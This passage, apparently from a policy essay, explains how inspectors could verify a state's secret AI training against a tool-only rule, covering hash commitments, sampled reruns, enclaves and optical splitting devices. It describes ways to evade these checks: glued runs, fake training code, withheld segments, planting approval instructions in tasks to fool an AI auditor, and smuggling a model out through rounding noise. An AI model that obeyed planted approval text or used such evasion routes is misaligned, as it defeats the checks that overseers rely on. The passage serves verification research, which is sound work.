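Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four parts: confirming that the declared training took place as declared, that it obeyed the rule, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no hidden chips exist. A cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

The first part starts with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint or to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If Larch gives the inspector the fingerprints of its training records, she learns nothing about the method, but if Larch later alters a record, she will find out when she sees it.

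Short, predictable records need extra protection. A list of tool permissions has few likely versions, so the inspector could hash each one until she found a match. Larch can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing the number only when it opens the record.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a complete procedure. The developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of training steps. For each segment, it saves the weights at the start and end, a list of the data used, and the optimizer state, which holds the running values the training software uses to adjust each weight. It hashes these records to produce short fingerprints, then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs until only one remains. That last fingerprint commits the developer to every record. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, an inspector needs only 17 other fingerprints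 to confirm that one segment of a 100,000-segment run belongs to the committed record.

The segments have to be chosen after the developer commits, since otherwise the developer could falsify only the segments that nobody was going to check. *SciCheck* chooses them using a number that does not yet exist when the developer commits, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public blockchain. Two rival governments might prefer a coin-flip protocol, in which each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them into a result that neither side could have controlled.

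### Rerunning a sample

The inspector must now check whether the committed records are true. Scher and Thiergart want reruns done in a trusted data center, which resembles an earlier proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Shavit suggested a neutral cluster because zero-knowledge proofs need too much computing at this scale, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such ideas.

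Baker and colleagues explain how both sides could trust the same building. The inspectors supply, guard and run the computers, so that Larch cannot fake the results. Larch controls everything that leaves the building. It can shield the building against radio signals, search people at the exit and watch what appears on the screens.

Larch opens the records of the chosen segments inside the cluster, and the computers check that their fingerprints match the commitment. They load the starting weights, repeat the training steps on the declared data, and compare the result with the declared end weights. If Larch declared a segment of accounting questions but really trained the model in the simulated office, the rerun on the questions would end with weights different from the declared ones.

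Even an honest rerun rarely matches the declared weights exactly, because chips round their numbers and the order in which thousands of them add up results can vary. *SciCheck* therefore measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The rerun ends very close to the declared weights if the segment is honest, but not if it was invented.

Rerunning the training keeps the method secret only if the inspectors' computers are secure, because those computers need almost the entire training recipe. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, lists what a rerun requires: the starting model, the data and its order, the optimizer, the update rule, the source of randomness and the numerical settings.

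A dishonest developer could also write code that only appears to train a model. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that copies the desired weights from a file disguised as data, so every rerun reproduces them exactly. They would require the code to have the normal structure of training, with separate functions for scoring the model's output, calculating the adjustments to its weights and applying them. The inspector's own software would connect the functions, and each could perform only its own task.

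Their strongest defense against faked records is to make the developer use the data in a random order that it did not choose, because many tricks need a carefully arranged sequence. This does not work for online reinforcement learning, which agentic training usually uses, because the model generates its own data during training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead, but they treat that as an open research problem. The defense is therefore weakest for the kind of training that a tool-only rule forbids.

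### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose Larch's run has 100,000 segments and the inspector draws some at random, as she could with training episodes. The chance of drawing at least one segment with undeclared agent training depends on the share of segments that contain it:

1 − (1 − share)^(number of reruns)

The table gives the results for several cases.

| What the developer hides | 300 reruns | 3,000 reruns |
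|---|---|---|
| Agent training in 1 percent of segments | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| Agent training in 0.1 percent of segments | 26% | 95% |
| Agent training in 16 of the 100,000 segments | 5% | 38% |
| One false segment that joins two different runs | 0.3% | 3% |
| Agent training only in the 10 percent of segments that the state withholds | 0% | 0% |

The third row matters because 16 updates were enough for the large gain in *Openhagen Worlds*.

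The fourth row describes what Baker and colleagues call a "glue-ing" attack. Larch trains an agent off the record and presents it as the next stage of an honest run, so the only false segment is the one at the join. Random sampling will almost certainly miss it. A test that takes little compute and is run on every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights, does better.

More reruns take more computing. If a run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 100,000 segments, each segment takes 10²¹. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 35 percent of capacity, would need about 10 days for 300 reruns and 99 days for 3,000. Storage needs are also large. At three terabytes for each copy of the weights, the 100,000 starting points would fill 300 petabytes, not counting the optimizer state.

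An inspector could learn more from each rerun by choosing suspicious segments. *ReplayAudit* (2026) picks some of its targets using measurements logged during training, and earlier researchers suggested replaying the segments that changed the weights most. However, a developer that knows which signals inspectors look for can try to suppress them, so a careful inspector would still choose some segments at random.

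No sampling plan covers the case in the last row. If the state withholds 10 percent of the segments and all the agent training is there, 300 clean reruns are evidence only about the other 90 percent. From the commitment, the inspector would still know that 10,000 segments were missing and that together they used 10²⁵ operations, which is probably plenty to turn a capable pretrained model into an agent.

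The check would be weaker if the state could refuse segments after seeing which ones were drawn. If 1 percent of segments hide agent training, about three of the 300 drawn would be incriminating, and the state could refuse those three on security grounds without attracting much notice. An agreement would have to make the state list the segments it is withholding before the draw, or count every later refusal as a failure.

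### A checker that returns one word

A rerun shows whether a record is true, but not whether the training was legal. If Larch honestly commits to training in the simulated office, every rerun will match. A person or program still has to examine the tasks to decide whether they are agentic, and if the tasks are secret, this has to happen inside the trusted cluster.

Baker and colleagues consider fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors. A fixed test for a tool-only rule might fail any run in which an episode exceeds 20 actions, the model can use a command line, or the score drops when the model asks for help. Larch's 400-action episodes would fail this test. But a fixed test is easy to design around. Larch could give the model a tool called "calculator" that secretly runs whole programs, so that one action replaces fifty.

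A human auditor can change her questions as she learns more, but she would leave knowing the method. An AI auditor can also adapt, and the host can erase its memory afterward. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no public test appears to have pitted an AI auditor against a developer trying to fool it, for instance by planting text in the tasks that tells the auditor to approve them.

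Even a small error rate produces many false flags in a large training set. A checker that wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand would flag about 2,200 of the tasks in *Avalon-M1*. Failing developers for a single flag would therefore fail honest ones, but tolerating 2,200 flags would let a dishonest developer hide twice as many agentic tasks as *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* used for its whole training run. The checker would need a way to settle doubtful cases inside the cluster, perhaps by passing them to a different model.

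The checker's answers can also reveal parts of the method. One pass-or-fail verdict gives away very little, but an inspector who chooses the questions could learn a secret setting in the recipe from many verdicts, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one value from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). So the host has to know what kinds of test the checker can run and limit how many bits it outputs. The nuclear information barriers worked the same way, with a few lights whose meaning both sides had agreed beforehand.

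Agreeing on what the light means is harder. A detector can measure plutonium's mass and mix of isotopes, but calling training "agentic" is a judgment about what a task teaches. Baker and colleagues warn that verifying a technical rule is useful only if the rule serves the policy's purpose. A limit of 20 actions is easy to check, but it would ban some harmless training, such as on long mathematical proofs, and permit short tasks that build skills an agent needs. Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders argue about such cases without seeing anyone's training data.

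### What exists so far

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build several independent layers of verification, but that the technical layers would probably be open to evasion until there had been "substantial progress" in research. Funding was small for such a task. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

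Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They thought the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, and they called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They were more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and monitors it, estimating that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also argued that more access, such as physical visits to data centers, can often make up for missing technology. Classification takes away that access, so secret programs need the technology most.

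Several prototypes appeared in 2026. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update of a training run in a chain of hashes and replays randomly chosen updates during the run. It takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update to avoid saving full copies of the model. The fingerprint forces anyone cheating to change many numbers at once, which makes a replay more likely to expose the change. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

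This is a big improvement on full cryptographic proofs. One proof method that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters. But the model in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* is about 177 times the size of their largest model. Their fast version also relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. They present this as an engineering assumption, and a state intelligence service would be much harder to defend against than a researcher competing for a leaderboard place.

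Other teams replay training inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts the data it processes. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer who has paid someone else to fine-tune a model reruns blocks of the training in an enclave and compares the results with recorded hashes and values. Each block can run separately, so the customer can spread the work over many machines. This method suits a company checking a supplier, but nobody has shown it working on a large secret training run.

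*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic trial so far, which tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions. Google did not want to release the weights, and the evaluators did not want Google to see the questions. Both sides checked a signed fingerprint of the software in an enclave, loaded their secrets into the enclave, and ran only code that both had approved. The evaluators received overall scores, and the team then shut the enclave down. A predecessor of the system tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, on five questions in a 2024 trial.

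Either side could also black out parts of its code. The enclave then checked that the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. For Larch's reward file, the same method could show that the six covered lines only compare ledger entries and change the score, which is the kind of assurance a host is asked to give under managed access. However, Trask and colleagues tested a finished model, and checking training would require putting much larger records through the enclave.

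### Hardware that neither side can rig

Trusting an enclave requires trusting the company that made its chip. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee fails if the chip maker and the cloud operator collude. In their trial, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the chip makers not to collude with it. A commercial evaluator can reasonably accept that, but a Chinese inspector checking an American defense run would have to trust American chip makers, which must obey American law.

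The state under inspection also controls the building, which makes physical tampering a risk. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that newer enclaves are designed for speed even when that makes them less resistant to physical attack. That trade-off is sensible for a cloud company that guards its own machines, but not when the state being inspected guards them. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. They also estimate that replacing four million AI chips whose security features turned out to be bad would cost about $120 billion.

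Baker and colleagues prefer to separate the machines used for training from those used for checking, so that each side can closely inspect the checking machines. But reruns match best on the same type of chip, and the inspector may not trust that type. The inspector could simulate the chip in software on machines it does trust, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation. At that rate, the 10-day job of 300 reruns would take about 270 years on the same number of machines. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest converting the developer's code to run on other hardware, or taking apart a random sample of chips and comparing them with the published design.

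*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that neither the data center's operator nor the inspector has to trust. It would sit where the data center connects to the outside world and hash everything that passes. Simple glass optical splitters would send each side its own copy of the signal, so the operator could confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector could confirm that the hashes are correct. The inspector could later demand the data behind any hash and check it in a secure facility. If the operator misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random demands would give the inspector a 96 percent chance of catching it.

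Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even with the device in place, an operator could leak information by hiding messages in the slight variations that rounding causes in a model's answers. In the worst case, an operator with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also assumes that somebody is watching the building for other connections. It focuses on results leaving the site, so it would do less to expose a defense agency that trained an agent and used it inside the same building.

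### When the logs and the verdict are secret too

Although a fingerprint reveals nothing about the training method, a log of fingerprints shows when a run started, how many segments it had and, with the chip records, how much computing it used. An agency cannot share this information if the program's existence is classified, and even an agency that admits the program exists might consider its schedule and scale secret.

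Publishing the verdict raises a similar problem, because an official would first have to decide that "fail" reveals nothing classified. If the agency published every pass and classified every failure, readers would soon learn that a missing result meant a failure, and a cautious agency might then classify both. An agreement could avoid this by listing the permitted answers in advance and setting dates on which the checker reports on every registered run. Nuclear negotiators agreed on what the lights on their inspection boxes could show before they built the boxes. They could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act's provision for arms-control checks, which has no equivalent for AI training.

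The trusted cluster would break ordinary secrecy rules because it would hold Secret files on computers that a foreign government had supplied and operated. Officials would probably insist on supplying the machines themselves or keeping them permanently, in which case the inspectors could never take them apart to look for tampering. It would help to use random selection, as nuclear engineers did for their boxes. The inspectors could randomly pick which computers to use from a larger batch and take the unused ones home to check for tampering.

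### Checks that leave the method alone

Some checks avoid these problems because they need no training records. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but not the constant exchange of numbers that a large training run requires. The inspector checks the cables and switches without seeing any code.

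A set of 128 chips as fast as those in the trusted cluster can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 years. A later training stage a hundredth that size would take about eight and a half months, so the limit would stop a secret site from building a frontier model but not from slowly turning an existing one into an agent.

Inspectors can also question a project's staff. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programs could begin sooner than any technical method, because large projects involve many people. They counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could show employees their employer's declaration in private and ask whether it is accurate. Employees could answer yes or no without describing the method. A secret project would have fewer people to ask, and if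 it were compartmentalized, most of them might not know what the others were training. Their answers would also be of little use if giving them were a crime, so a state that accepted such interviews would have to exempt those questions from its secrecy laws.
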